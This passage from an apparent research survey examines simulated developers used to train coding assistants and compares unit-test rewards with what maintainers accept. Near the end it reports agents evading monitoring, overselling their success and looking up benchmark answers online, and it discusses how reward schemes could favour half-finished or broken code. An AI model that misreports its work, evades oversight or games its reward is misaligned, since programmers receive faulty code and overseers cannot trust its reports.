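However, these figures probably understate how often goals change. Kim and colleagues had a language model flag possible reversals and checked only those conversations by hand, so they would have missed any the model overlooked. The writing sessions lasted about 15 minutes on average, which leaves little time to regret a decision. The survey dates from 2023, when assistants mostly completed lines of code and a prototype took much more work. A count of reversals also leaves out requests like the stop button, which add to the goal without replacing any of it. A constant c misrepresents those too, and they may be far more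 common.

The average also hides differences between programmers and between tasks. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey about vibe coding, reports that learning and experimentation were more prominent motives among novices. A request to fix a failing test has a p close to zero, and a fixed specification represents it well. A request to "show me how sales are going" could easily have a p above one third, where the question in the example is no longer worth asking. The wording of a request is a clue to which situation applies, but training with a simulator whose goal never changes doesn't reward the assistant for using that clue.

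## Scoring a simulator against recorded developer sessions

Before training an assistant with a simulated developer, researchers can use recorded sessions to check whether the simulator responds as real developers do. But each recording shows only how a developer reacted to one particular agent. Suppose the recorded agent commits the library's late-fee function without running it, and the developer writes, "undo that, test it with 30 days first." If a new agent tests the function before committing, that message no longer makes sense, and the recording doesn't show what the developer would have written instead. The assistant being trained is never the recorded agent, and its behavior keeps changing as it learns.

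A thorough check therefore has three steps:

1. Give the simulator a recorded conversation up to one of the developer's messages, have it write that message, and compare the result with the real one.
2. Reword the conversation without changing its content, and repeat the comparison. A simulator that depends on the exact wording will do worse.
3. Replay the session with agents that behave differently from the recorded one, and see whether the simulated user reacts as the real one would.

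The first two steps have a real message to compare with, but the third does not, so it needs an indirect test. *SWE-WhatIf*, published in November 2026, includes all three steps.

### Modeling what the developer wanted

*SWE-WhatIf* turns each recording into an intent model, which language models draft, review and revise. An intent is an outcome or piece of information the developer wanted. Each intent has criteria for when it is satisfied, and may have conditions for when the developer would raise or drop it. In one session, a developer asks for a change to a command-line tool so that a command prints its help text when it receives an argument without a flag (an option that says what the argument refers to).

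| Intent | Main criterion | When the simulated user can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Print the help text | The command otherwise behaves as before | In the opening request |
| Put the change on a new branch | Nothing is committed elsewhere | At any time |
| Review the change | The review ends in a verdict | Once the first intent is satisfied |
| Add a hint explaining why the help text appears | The hint is a small change | If a review suggests it |

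An intent is blocked until its conditions are met, then open until the simulated user mentions it, and then raised. It ends as satisfied, dropped or abandoned, and counts as abandoned if the agent makes no progress on it for four turns. After each agent turn, a language model judges the criteria and conditions, ordinary code updates the states, and a language model writes the simulated user's next message. To write it, the model uses a style profile computed from the real messages, which includes features such as their length and whether the developer wrote "please".

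In one replay, the new agent's review of the change suggested no hint, so the simulated user never asked for one. In another, the review suggested a hint, and the user asked for it. This is more flexible than ColBench's fixed goal, but the simulated user can only ask for things the real developer asked for in the recording, so a new agent's draft can't prompt a new request.

The study used 89 sessions, 65 from *SWE-Together* and 24 from a newer release of SWE-chat. Of the 491 intents in these sessions, 291 had a condition for raising them, but only six had a condition for dropping them. The third test requires at least one pushback per session, so the study excludes sessions in which the developer never objected.

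### Matching the recorded replies

The researchers compared four simulators, all running on the same language model. The one from *SWE-Together* follows a conditional script that lists the real developer's later messages and when to send each one. The one from *SWE-INTERACT* plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time. A goal-prompted simulator receives the list of intents and criteria.

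Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how similar each simulated reply was to the real one in content and style. The researchers converted the average rating r to a scale of 0 to 100 using 100(r − 1)/4. The last column of the table shows the result of the third test, explained below.

| Simulator | One reply | Three replies in a row | One reply, reworded session | Win rate for the agent that avoids objections |
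|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 26.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 55.1% |
| *SWE-INTERACT* | 35.0 | 31.4 | 35.8 | 50.6% |
| *SWE-Together* | 51.3 | 40.4 | 48.1 | 55.6% |
| *SWE-WhatIf* | 53.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 66.3% |

The top score of 53.2 corresponds to a rating of about 3.1 out of 5, and 51.3 to about 3.05. Most of this small lead comes from style (57.0 against 53.7), since the content scores are almost equal (49.5 against 49.0). All four simulators do worse when they write three replies in a row and build on their own earlier messages, as they would in training.

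These scores show whether a simulator can reproduce a session it was built from, not how well it predicts unseen behavior. The scripts and intent models come from the same recordings as the replies in the test, so the simulators already had information about the answers. Reproducing a known session is necessary for a faithful replay, but it is much easier than predicting a developer's next session.

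Rewording the sessions lowered the scores of the two leading simulators by three or four points and barely affected the other two. The goal-prompted simulator's score changed little, mainly because its replies are too general to depend on the wording. A small drop is therefore a good sign only if the original score was reasonably high.

### Changing the agent's behavior

For the third test, a language model lists every agent action that the recorded developer objected to. It then writes instructions for two new agents, one that repeats those actions and one that avoids them. If a developer complained that the agent had committed every staged change without asking, the first new agent always does the same, and the second asks which changes to include. The real developer would presumably object less to the second agent, so its replays should score higher.

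The score is burden-adjusted success,

B = s(n_real + 1)/(n_sim + 1),

where s is the percentage of the session's goals that the agent met, according to a language model. The other two terms are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals, the real user sent 4 messages and the simulated user sends 9, then

B = 80% × (4 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 40%.

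The agent loses half its score because the user had to write twice as many messages, including the opening one. With *SWE-WhatIf*'s simulator, the agent that avoided objections won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. It did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. With the other three simulators, its win rate did not differ significantly from 50%.

This is good evidence that the simulated user responds to the behavior that bothered the real one, but it doesn't show that the simulated user writes what the real one would have written, because the real developers never worked with the new agents. The ideal win rate is also unknown, because an agent can avoid every objectionable action and still write worse code by chance.

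The formula itself affects the result because it counts "go on" as much as a detailed correction. This puts a simulator that often tells the agent to continue at a disadvantage. With *SWE-Together*'s simulator, the agent that avoided objections met more goals but received more messages in a quarter of the tasks. User Correction, that benchmark's own measure of burden, gives a correction a weight of 1, a gentle nudge 0.2 and an approval 0.

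Burden-adjusted success would also need changes before it could serve as a training reward. In the example, going from 4 simulated messages to 5 lowers the score from 80% to 66.7%, whereas Zeng and colleagues' penalty for user effort could subtract at most one percentage point over a whole conversation. The score can also exceed 100%. An agent that meets half the goals with one simulated message after the opening gets 50% × 5/2 = 125%, so training could favor doing half the job quickly.

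### A simulated developer who passes for human and seldom objects

*SWE-Together*, which Meta researchers published in June 2026, tested whether people could tell its simulated user from a real one. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions and chose the one they thought had the real user. They picked the simulated session in 46% of 312 judgments, with a confidence interval of 40.5% to 51.6%. Because that interval includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing, the study found no reliable sign that they could tell the difference.

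The interval is probably too narrow. It matches the interval for 312 independent judgments, but the judgments came from four people looking at 156 pairs built from 52 tasks. Even so, the annotators clearly did not find the simulated sessions easy to spot.

*SWE-WhatIf* appears to contradict this. It checked 178 replays with each simulator for four kinds of error. The table shows the percentage of replays with at least one such error.

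| Simulator | Asks too early | Asks for extra work | Stays passive | Omits a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| *SWE-INTERACT* | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| *SWE-Together* | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| *SWE-WhatIf* | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

A passive message lets the agent continue at a point where the real user intervened, or keeps the session going after the real user stopped. *SWE-Together*'s simulator wrote at least one passive message in 96.1% of its replays.

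Both findings can be true because they measure different things. The annotators judged whether a session looked human, and real developers often write "ok, continue." Such a message counts as passive only when compared with what the real developer did, so a message can seem natural and still be wrong.

The percentage also counts replays with at least one passive message, so the share of messages that are passive could be much lower. For example, if each replay had ten user messages and each message had an independent 28% chance of being passive, about 96% of replays would contain at least one. The real share of passive messages may be higher or lower than 28%.

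The two studies also ran the simulator differently. In the simulator's own benchmark, it stays silent by default, and the agent resumes with a neutral "continue". In the later study, every simulator had to reply after each agent turn, which probably turned some of those silences into passive messages. The later study also used agents instructed to repeat or avoid certain actions, while the annotators saw sessions with agents that had no such instructions. When an agent departed from the recording, the script often had no suitable message, so the simulator accepted the work or told the agent to carry on.

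A language model was much better than the annotators at spotting the simulator, and it did better when it saw whole sessions than single messages. Based on the figures in *SWE-WhatIf*, it picked out the real user in about 98% of whole-session comparisons with *SWE-Together*'s simulator and about 76% of single-message comparisons. For *SWE-WhatIf*'s own simulator, the figures were about 75% and 70%.

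For training, the simulator's passivity matters more than the detection rate. *SWE-Together* reports that its simulator expressed between 71% and 74% of the original requests, weighted by how fully it covered them. An assistant can't learn to respond to an objection that the simulated developer never makes, and it may be penalized for missing a requirement it never received. Missing requirements were also a problem in *SWE-INTERACT*, where a language model labeled the failed runs and about 12% of its labels were for requirements the simulator had never mentioned.

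### How the simulator affects the ranking of agents

Researchers already use replays to compare agents. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), for example, gives a simulator a summary of everything the original developer asked for. The summary leaves out the original agent's choices so that the new agent can make its own.

*SWE-WhatIf* ranked five models on 58 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 first. The order changed when the researchers looked separately at tasks with reactive intents, which the user raises only if something specific happens during the work, such as a test failing.

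| Model | Goals met, no reactive intents | Burden-adjusted success | Goals met, with reactive intents | Burden-adjusted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.9% | 79.4% | 55.4% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.6% | 70.6% | 55.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.9% | 86.3% | 46.6% | 63.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.5% | 76.9% | 43.4% | 63.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 68.2% | 51.1% | 63.0% |

GPT-6 Sol falls from first place to fourth when requests arise during the work, and Sonnet rises from fourth to first. Sonnet's score goes up even though it meets fewer goals, because the simulated user needed few messages compared with the real one. The two groups have only 35 and 23 tasks, with one run per model, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that a simulator that never raises new requests could favor the wrong assistant for developers who often do.

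*SWE-WhatIf*'s overall ranking of five models agreed slightly more closely than *SWE-Together*'s with that of Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions. Of the ten possible pairs of models, *SWE-WhatIf* ranked nine in the same order as Agent Arena, and *SWE-Together* ranked eight.

Changing the language model behind the simulator can also change how coding agents rank. *SWE-INTERACT* tested agents on 75 tasks with a simulated user that can read files and inspect the agent's changes. The persona and instructions stayed the same when the model playing the user changed. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the user, GPT-5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%, a gap of only two tasks. With GPT-5.5 as the user, GPT-5.5 solved 24.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30.7%.

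There is little evidence that this simulated user is realistic. Its persona comes from SWE-chat and makes conversations longer than a neutral prompt does, but the only direct comparison with a real session is one example about a different task. Its low scores in *SWE-WhatIf* are also inconclusive, because the researchers removed its ability to inspect files.

### Replaying users' own sessions

*SWE-WhatIf* also showed its simulator's replays to the people it was imitating. Sixteen users of coding agents each supplied a recorded session and predicted how three agents would rank on it. They then read replays of up to three turns with each agent, without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking and ten changed their first choice. Twelve learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session.

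Participants marked 49% of the simulated messages as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Five participants found their simulated selves wordier or more formal than they were. Three found them too persistent, including one whose simulated self kept demanding a live test after the agent explained that it had no network access.

The replays clearly influenced these users' opinions, but the study doesn't show that their new rankings were better, because nobody tested the agents on further work. The study could also have checked the simulator directly by having participants write their own reply to each new agent before seeing the simulated one. That would have supplied the real reactions that the third test lacks.

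### Imitating one developer or developers in general

A simulator can sound like a developer without resembling any particular one. CooperBench's *User.skill*, a report from June 2026, tested for this by turning each SWE-chat user's past sessions into a folder of notes. A simulator then used the notes to write that user's next message in a session it had not seen. The researchers scored the simulator's messages for nine users and compared the results with those it got using a different user's folder. If the notes capture something personal, the simulator should do better with the user's own folder.

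With the first version of the simulator, the content score was higher with the right folder (25.2 out of 100) than with the wrong one (20.6). The researchers then added general guidance on how developers steer a session. The messages became more realistic, but most of the right folder's advantage disappeared. The content score was 26.4 with the right folder and 30.2 with the wrong one, and the simulator matched the type of the real message equally often with either. Only the realism score was still higher with the right folder, at 36.0 compared with 32.3. With so few users, these differences could easily be noise.

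The mix of messages is more revealing:

| What the message does | Real users | Improved simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the work or tells the agent to proceed | 28% | 54% |
| Refines or redirects the work | 19% | 4% |
| Reports a bug | 13% | 8% |
| Pushes back | 11% | 8% |
| Interrupts the agent | 9% | 0% |

The simulator's instructions described interrupting and pushing back, but it never interrupted and approved about twice as often as real users did. It chose the same type of message as the real user 29.2% of the time. If that figure uses the categories in the table, a program that always approved would have scored about 28%. CooperBench proposes first picking the message type at random, in proportion to how often the real user sends each type, and then writing the text. That would fix the proportions, but the simulator could still object at the wrong moments.

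*UserBench* (Li, 2026) is a larger public benchmark of this kind, with 620 messages from 62 developers. A simulator scores a point if its message is the same type as the real one (approval, criticism, instruction or question). For each developer, the benchmark uses the ten available messages with the shortest preceding history, so it provides little evidence about behavior late in a long session.

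Average scores can also hide which people a simulator represents well. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 pairs of real and simulated general conversations and found that models were better at simulating people whose writing resembled the models' own. A training set of such simulated users would underrepresent people who write differently.

### Comparing simulators with 451 people

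Researchers can find out how people react to a new agent by having them work with it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Xuhui Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work with an agent across 165 tasks, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. The tasks were airline and retail customer service, not programming, and the researchers warn that the findings may not extend to coding. The participants were crowdworkers in the United States playing assigned customers, so they had no real flight or refund at stake.

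The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers were more polite than people. Of the messages people wrote, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with only 1% of GPT-4o's. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to people that combined behavior, task success and ratings of the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

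Telling a simulator to behave more realistically made it less realistic overall. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human share of 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human share of 6%, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

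The study also compared people's judgments with a rule-based reward, which was 1 if the database ended in the expected state and 0 otherwise. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Either the participants or the reward could be wrong in these cases, since a customer may not notice a wrong database entry, and later audits found errors in the benchmark's tasks and rewards. But the reward was a poor measure of whether customers felt they had got what they wanted. Hidden unit tests are also rule-based, but this result doesn't show how often programmers would disagree with them.

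### Likeness and training value

Training with a simulator favors whichever assistant behavior gets more reward with that simulator. For the training to help real developers, the same behavior should usually get more reward with them too. A simulator's similarity to recorded messages doesn't measure this, because each recorded message responds to only one way of behaving.

Suppose a developer sends ten messages, nine of which mean "go on" and one of which rejects an unrequested change. A simulator that always writes "go on" matches nine of the ten, but gives the assistant no reason to avoid the change. Another simulator might raise the objection at the right moment but write every message in stiff prose. It would score lower on style but probably train the assistant better. *SWE-WhatIf*'s third test comes closest to measuring what matters for training, because it checks whether the simulator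 favors the better of two behaviors, though only for behaviors the recorded developer had objected to.

Existing scores can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Hengguang Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, such as by changing the user's goal or telling the user to approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures, including one adapted from *SWE-Together*, detected only five or six of the ten faults. Their combined scores even favored the simulators that approved broken work. An assistant rewarded during training for such a user's approval could learn to hand in broken code.

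The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also designed the faults. They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games. The simulator that behaved most like the users was not the best at reproducing a reference ranking of agents. If likeness to users doesn't reliably identify the best simulator for ranking agents, it is unlikely to do so for training them.

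A low score is often more useful than a high one because researchers can use it to rule out a simulator for some purposes without training anything. An assistant can't learn to handle interruptions from a simulator that never interrupts, or learn to ask questions from one that states every requirement in its first message. A high score doesn't show that a simulator will train a helpful assistant. Suh and colleagues tested this directly by measuring how well assistants trained with different simulators worked with people, but only on writing tasks. *SWE-WhatIf*, *SWE-Together*, *SWE-INTERACT* and *User.skill* did not train assistants with their simulators, so it is unknown whether the simulator with the most lifelike messages would also produce the most helpful coding assistant.

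## Checking the unit-test reward against what programmers accept

Even if a simulated developer behaved exactly like a real one, the assistant would still learn from a terminal reward that depends on hidden unit tests. Besides testing the code, a real programmer may read it and consider whether it belongs in the project before keeping, changing or discarding it. If these decisions often disagree with the test results, training can raise the reward without giving programmers better code.

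### What a passing test establishes

A reward of 1 in ColBench means that the assistant's function matches the reference code on ten test inputs, but the function may still be wrong on others. In the library example, the function without a maximum fee would have earned full reward if two of the ten tests had not involved fees above 500 cents.

The tests also don't check how the code produces its outputs. If the library's software already has a function that applies the maximum to every kind of charge, a programmer would want the assistant to use it. Code that repeats the number 500 instead passes the same ten tests, but when the library raises its maximum, late fees will still be capped at the old one.

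*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a real case of such a delayed problem. An agent changed a program that reads schedules for automatic jobs, and its change passed the tests for that task and the next one. A later task was to accept "sun" at the end of a range of weekdays. An agent solved this task when it built on the human developers' version, but it failed 8 of 10 tests when it built on the earlier agent's version, because code unrelated to the task used names that were now undefined. This single case doesn't show how often changes that pass their tests cause problems later.

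Programmers sometimes object to code that works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark whose grading criteria come from maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. One task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The warning looks right today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainers' criteria treat this as a reason to reject the code.

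Programmers may also object to changes they didn't request. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 7,660 test-passing solutions by 18 models, removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of a solution's blocks were not needed to pass the tests. Of these blocks, 89% still affected the program's behavior.

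The 11% of the code that wasn't needed to pass the tests isn't necessarily unwanted. When the researchers applied the same procedure to the human developers' solutions, a third of all the code blocks weren't needed either. Averaged by solution, which gives small solutions as much weight as large ones, the developers had slightly more unneeded code (13.6%) than the agents. Under a stricter check that also used the developers' solutions as a guide, the agents had more. The safest conclusion is that much of what developers write on purpose makes no difference to the test results, so an assistant can't learn to write it from a reward based on those results.

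Unit tests often don't check security. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, an evaluation by the security company Endor Labs, reports that the model passed 82.1% of functional checks and 34.1% of security checks. If both figures refer to the same tasks, the code worked but was insecure in at least 48% of them.

Finally, the tests may not match what the programmer wanted. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes changes that follow the request, suit the project's style and pass the tests, but break an unwritten business rule. An expert notices the problem only when they see the result. Letting the assistant write the tests doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues point out that the programmer then has to check both the code and whether the tests express the intent.

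### Maintainers' reviews of code that passed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. In *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the results and judged that none could be added to the project without further work.

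Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that each would take about 26 minutes to fix, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. Four is a very small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

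The second study is much stronger. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 issues and decided whether they would accept each solution or request changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

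The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that their projects had accepted years earlier, and this time they accepted only 68%. The researchers treated this as the highest rate that good code could be expected to reach, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted rate was 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than test pass rates (standard error 2.7). Roughly half of the solutions that passed would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points.

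The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting solutions: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem, which the tests are supposed to catch. With newer Claude models, maintainers rejected fewer solutions for basic faults and more for poor code quality, and then quality improved too. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

The comparison with human code is unequal because the human solutions had already been through review, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers also couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks. But the researchers told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. With only one or two maintainers per project, some of that variation may come from personal standards.

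For assistants that talk with the user, one attempt without feedback is probably too harsh a test. A programmer who dislikes the code's style can say so, and the assistant can fix it in the next message. But an assistant trained in ColBench gets no practice responding to such complaints, because its simulated developer doesn't make them, and the unit-test reward would be the same if it did.

The gap may also be smaller for ColBench's own tasks. Each solution is a function of up to 50 lines with no surrounding project, so there are few conventions to violate and little other code to break. The maintainers, by contrast, reviewed changes to large projects, and none of those changes came from an assistant known to have trained with a simulated developer.

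### When acceptable code fails

The opposite error also occurs, when code that programmers would accept fails a test. In the library example, the reference function returns 0 for a negative number of days. An assistant might write a function that gives an error message instead, because a book can't be minus two days late. Many programmers would accept this or even prefer it. But if one of the ten tests used −2 days, the terminal reward would be 0.

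OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined how often this kind of mismatch affects SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them (27.4% of the full set) to be broken. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

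Good code could fail because some tests required implementation details that the request never mentioned, some requests left out a requirement that the tests enforced, and others were misleading. Other tests covered too little, so incomplete code could pass. Inadequate test coverage was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark. In the agent-assisted review, the figure was 4.1%.

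If the request omits a requirement that the hidden specification includes, the assistant can learn it by asking the simulated developer. Problems caused by overly strict tests are harder to fix in conversation, because an assistant has no reason to ask whether an error message must have a particular wording.

Whitfill and colleagues found far fewer good solutions that failed the tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed solutions across 27 issues and considered a failed solution acceptable on only one issue. The sample was small and not random. The benchmarks also differ, since people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that would reject valid solutions. Together, the studies suggest that how often tests reject good solutions depends heavily on how carefully someone has checked the tests.

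### How often the reward points the wrong way

The two-by-two table below shows both errors with invented numbers. In this example, programmers accept half of the code that passes the unit tests, which is close to the adjusted result for maintainers, and a tenth of the code that fails.

| 100 attempts (invented numbers) | Programmer would accept | Programmer would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
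| Passes the hidden tests | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fails the hidden tests | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

On individual attempts, the reward is wrong in 34 cases out of 100. Thirty attempts receive a reward of 1 although the programmer would reject them, and four receive a reward of 0 although the programmer would accept them.

This overstates how often training goes in the wrong direction, because algorithms such as GRPO learn from differences between attempts at the same task. What matters is which of two attempts gets more reward. Suppose we draw two attempts at random, and every task has the proportions in the table. The chance that one is accepted and passes while the other is rejected and fails is

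2 × 0.30 × 0.36 = 0.216.

In these pairs, the reward favors the right attempt. The chance that it favors the wrong one, because the rejected attempt passes and the accepted one fails, is

2 × 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.024.

There is also a chance that the programmer would accept only one of the two although both get the same reward:

2 × 0.30 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.04 × 0.36 = 0.2088.

In total, the programmer would accept exactly one attempt in about 45% of pairs. The next table breaks down those pairs. Its last column repeats the calculation for a stronger assistant that passes the tests 90% of the time, assuming the acceptance rates for passing and failing code don't change.

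| Which attempt gets more reward? | 60% of attempts pass | 90% of attempts pass |
|---|---|---|
| The one the programmer would accept | 48% | 16% |
| Neither | 47% | 82% |
| The one the programmer would reject | 5% | 2% |

On these numbers, the test reward seldom trains the assistant in the wrong direction and much more often gives it no direction. This happens more as the assistant improves, because most attempts then pass and the reward no longer distinguishes good code from code that merely works. The problem matters for current models, since the 18 that Goel and colleagues studied solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

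Errors are not spread evenly over tasks, although the calculation assumes they are. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't mention, almost every good solution to that task fails, and only the rare attempt that guesses the name is rewarded. In the earlier example, where one of five attempts succeeded, the success had a weight of +2, the largest in the group. If that attempt guessed the name but its code is ugly, the group's strongest training signal favors ugly code.

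A habit can also be harmful on average even when most comparisons are right. If adding extra checks everywhere raises the chance of passing by 2 percentage points but lowers the chance of acceptance by 10, training on tests will still encourage it. Goel and colleagues found a pattern that would fit this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks. Models that solved more tasks tended to write a smaller share of needed code (correlation −0.59). On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was close to zero. Both correlations compare finished models, so they can't show that test rewards caused either result.

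### Rankings by tests, votes and maintainers' criteria

*Copilot Arena* (2025) ranked ten models using more than 11,600 votes from programmers who were using a coding assistant in their own work. The ranking differed from those of benchmarks with fixed problems, and also from rankings based on votes in a chat window. Tests may miss some of what programmers care about, but the study suggests that the difference from benchmarks may arise because programmers brought different tasks. The result therefore doesn't show whether programmers' preferences would differ from test results on the same tasks.

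In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) turned three sets of fixed programming problems into conversations by making the requests vague and having a simulated user give feedback. They still used tests to score the models, but the models' ranking often changed. This supports evaluating assistants in conversation, but it isn't evidence about what programmers accept, because the users were simulated.

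Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lists results in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that allow a comparison between tests and maintainers' criteria. One benchmark, DeepSWE, uses only tests. The other, Cognition's own FrontierCode, gives a solution 0 if it violates any criterion the maintainers consider essential, such as correct behavior or leaving unrelated files alone. Otherwise the solution earns marks for the remaining criteria, such as readability.

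| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 (tests) | FrontierCode 1.1 (maintainers' criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% |
| SWE-2 | 73.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 44.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 50.9% |
| SWE-1.7 | 37.7% | 42.0% |

GPT-6 Astra is first in both columns, so the rankings partly agree. But Fable 5.1 is sixth on tests and second on the maintainers' criteria. By test results alone, it would rank below Kimi K3, which is sixth on the maintainers' criteria. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the grading can't explain every change in order, and several of the differences are small. SWE-2 and SWE-1.7 are Cognition's own models.

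Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) uses larger tasks and more essential criteria than the earlier version. It puts more weight on requirements that an assistant should infer from the code, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. SWE-2 scored higher than Grok 4.7 on the earlier version (50.0% against 47.6%) but lower on the new one (23.9% against 28.6%).

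These scores are average marks, not the share of solutions that a maintainer would accept. Automatic checks and a language model apply the written criteria, without a maintainer reading each solution. But even the best models of late 2026 lost many marks for faults that experienced maintainers care about, so the gap in the older reviews has probably not disappeared.

### What programmers keep

Measuring acceptance through usage data takes fewer resources. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into a commit. Baumann and colleagues found that, of all the code agents produced, people deleted 29.8% and the agents themselves overwrote about 8%. Excluding the code that agents overwrote, 65.4% survived.

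In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when the agent and the developer both contributed. The agent may have done better work in those sessions, or the developers may have examined it less.

Suppose two programmers receive the same 100 lines of code, 20 of which are faulty. The first reads everything and deletes the faulty lines, so code survival is 80%. The second commits the code without reading it, so survival is 100%. An assistant rewarded for survival would get a higher reward from the second programmer. Survival can also understate quality, because programmers delete prototypes and temporary scripts that have served their purpose.

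The security results are a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Baumann and colleagues used Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, to compare the files before and after each commit.

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent code that survived | New security findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote nearly everything | 65.0% | 0.47 |
| Both contributed | 55.9% | 0.15 |
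| The developer wrote everything | – | 0.12 |

The sessions with the highest survival also had the most security findings, at nearly four times the rate of code that developers wrote themselves. If survival were a good measure of quality, we would expect these sessions to have fewer findings. However, a finding is only a warning, and the three groups may have worked on different kinds of software. The data also can't separate the effect of the agent's code from the effect of careless review.

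The same question about scrutiny applies to how often projects merge agents' pull requests (changes submitted for approval). *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote for slow software. Of 30 fixes that projects accepted, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while nine had no significant effect or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the original slow code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. To avoid this problem, FrontierCode runs an assistant's tests on the unfixed program and requires them to fail.

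### The case for tests

One reason to use unit tests as the reward is that they save reviewing time. If an assistant made five attempts at each of 1,000 tasks and a programmer needed ten minutes to judge each attempt, one round of training would take more than 800 hours of reviewing. Automatic tests can judge the attempts without a person, and well-made tests give the same result every time. The maintainers, by contrast, rejected about a third of the human-written code that their own projects had once accepted.

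An assistant's confident summary of its work also has no effect on a unit test. But when an assistant tells a busy programmer that everything works, the programmer may believe it. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents severely evaded monitoring or oversold their success in a small share of SWE-chat sessions, with overselling in 1.8%. Overselling could well affect a reward based on approval, particularly if the approval comes from a simulated developer that rarely objects.

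An assistant can still cheat on unit tests, though flattery is unlikely to raise its score. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the original human solution online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark gives 0 to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet. Keeping the tests hidden prevents an assistant from writing code for those particular inputs, but not from looking up the answer.

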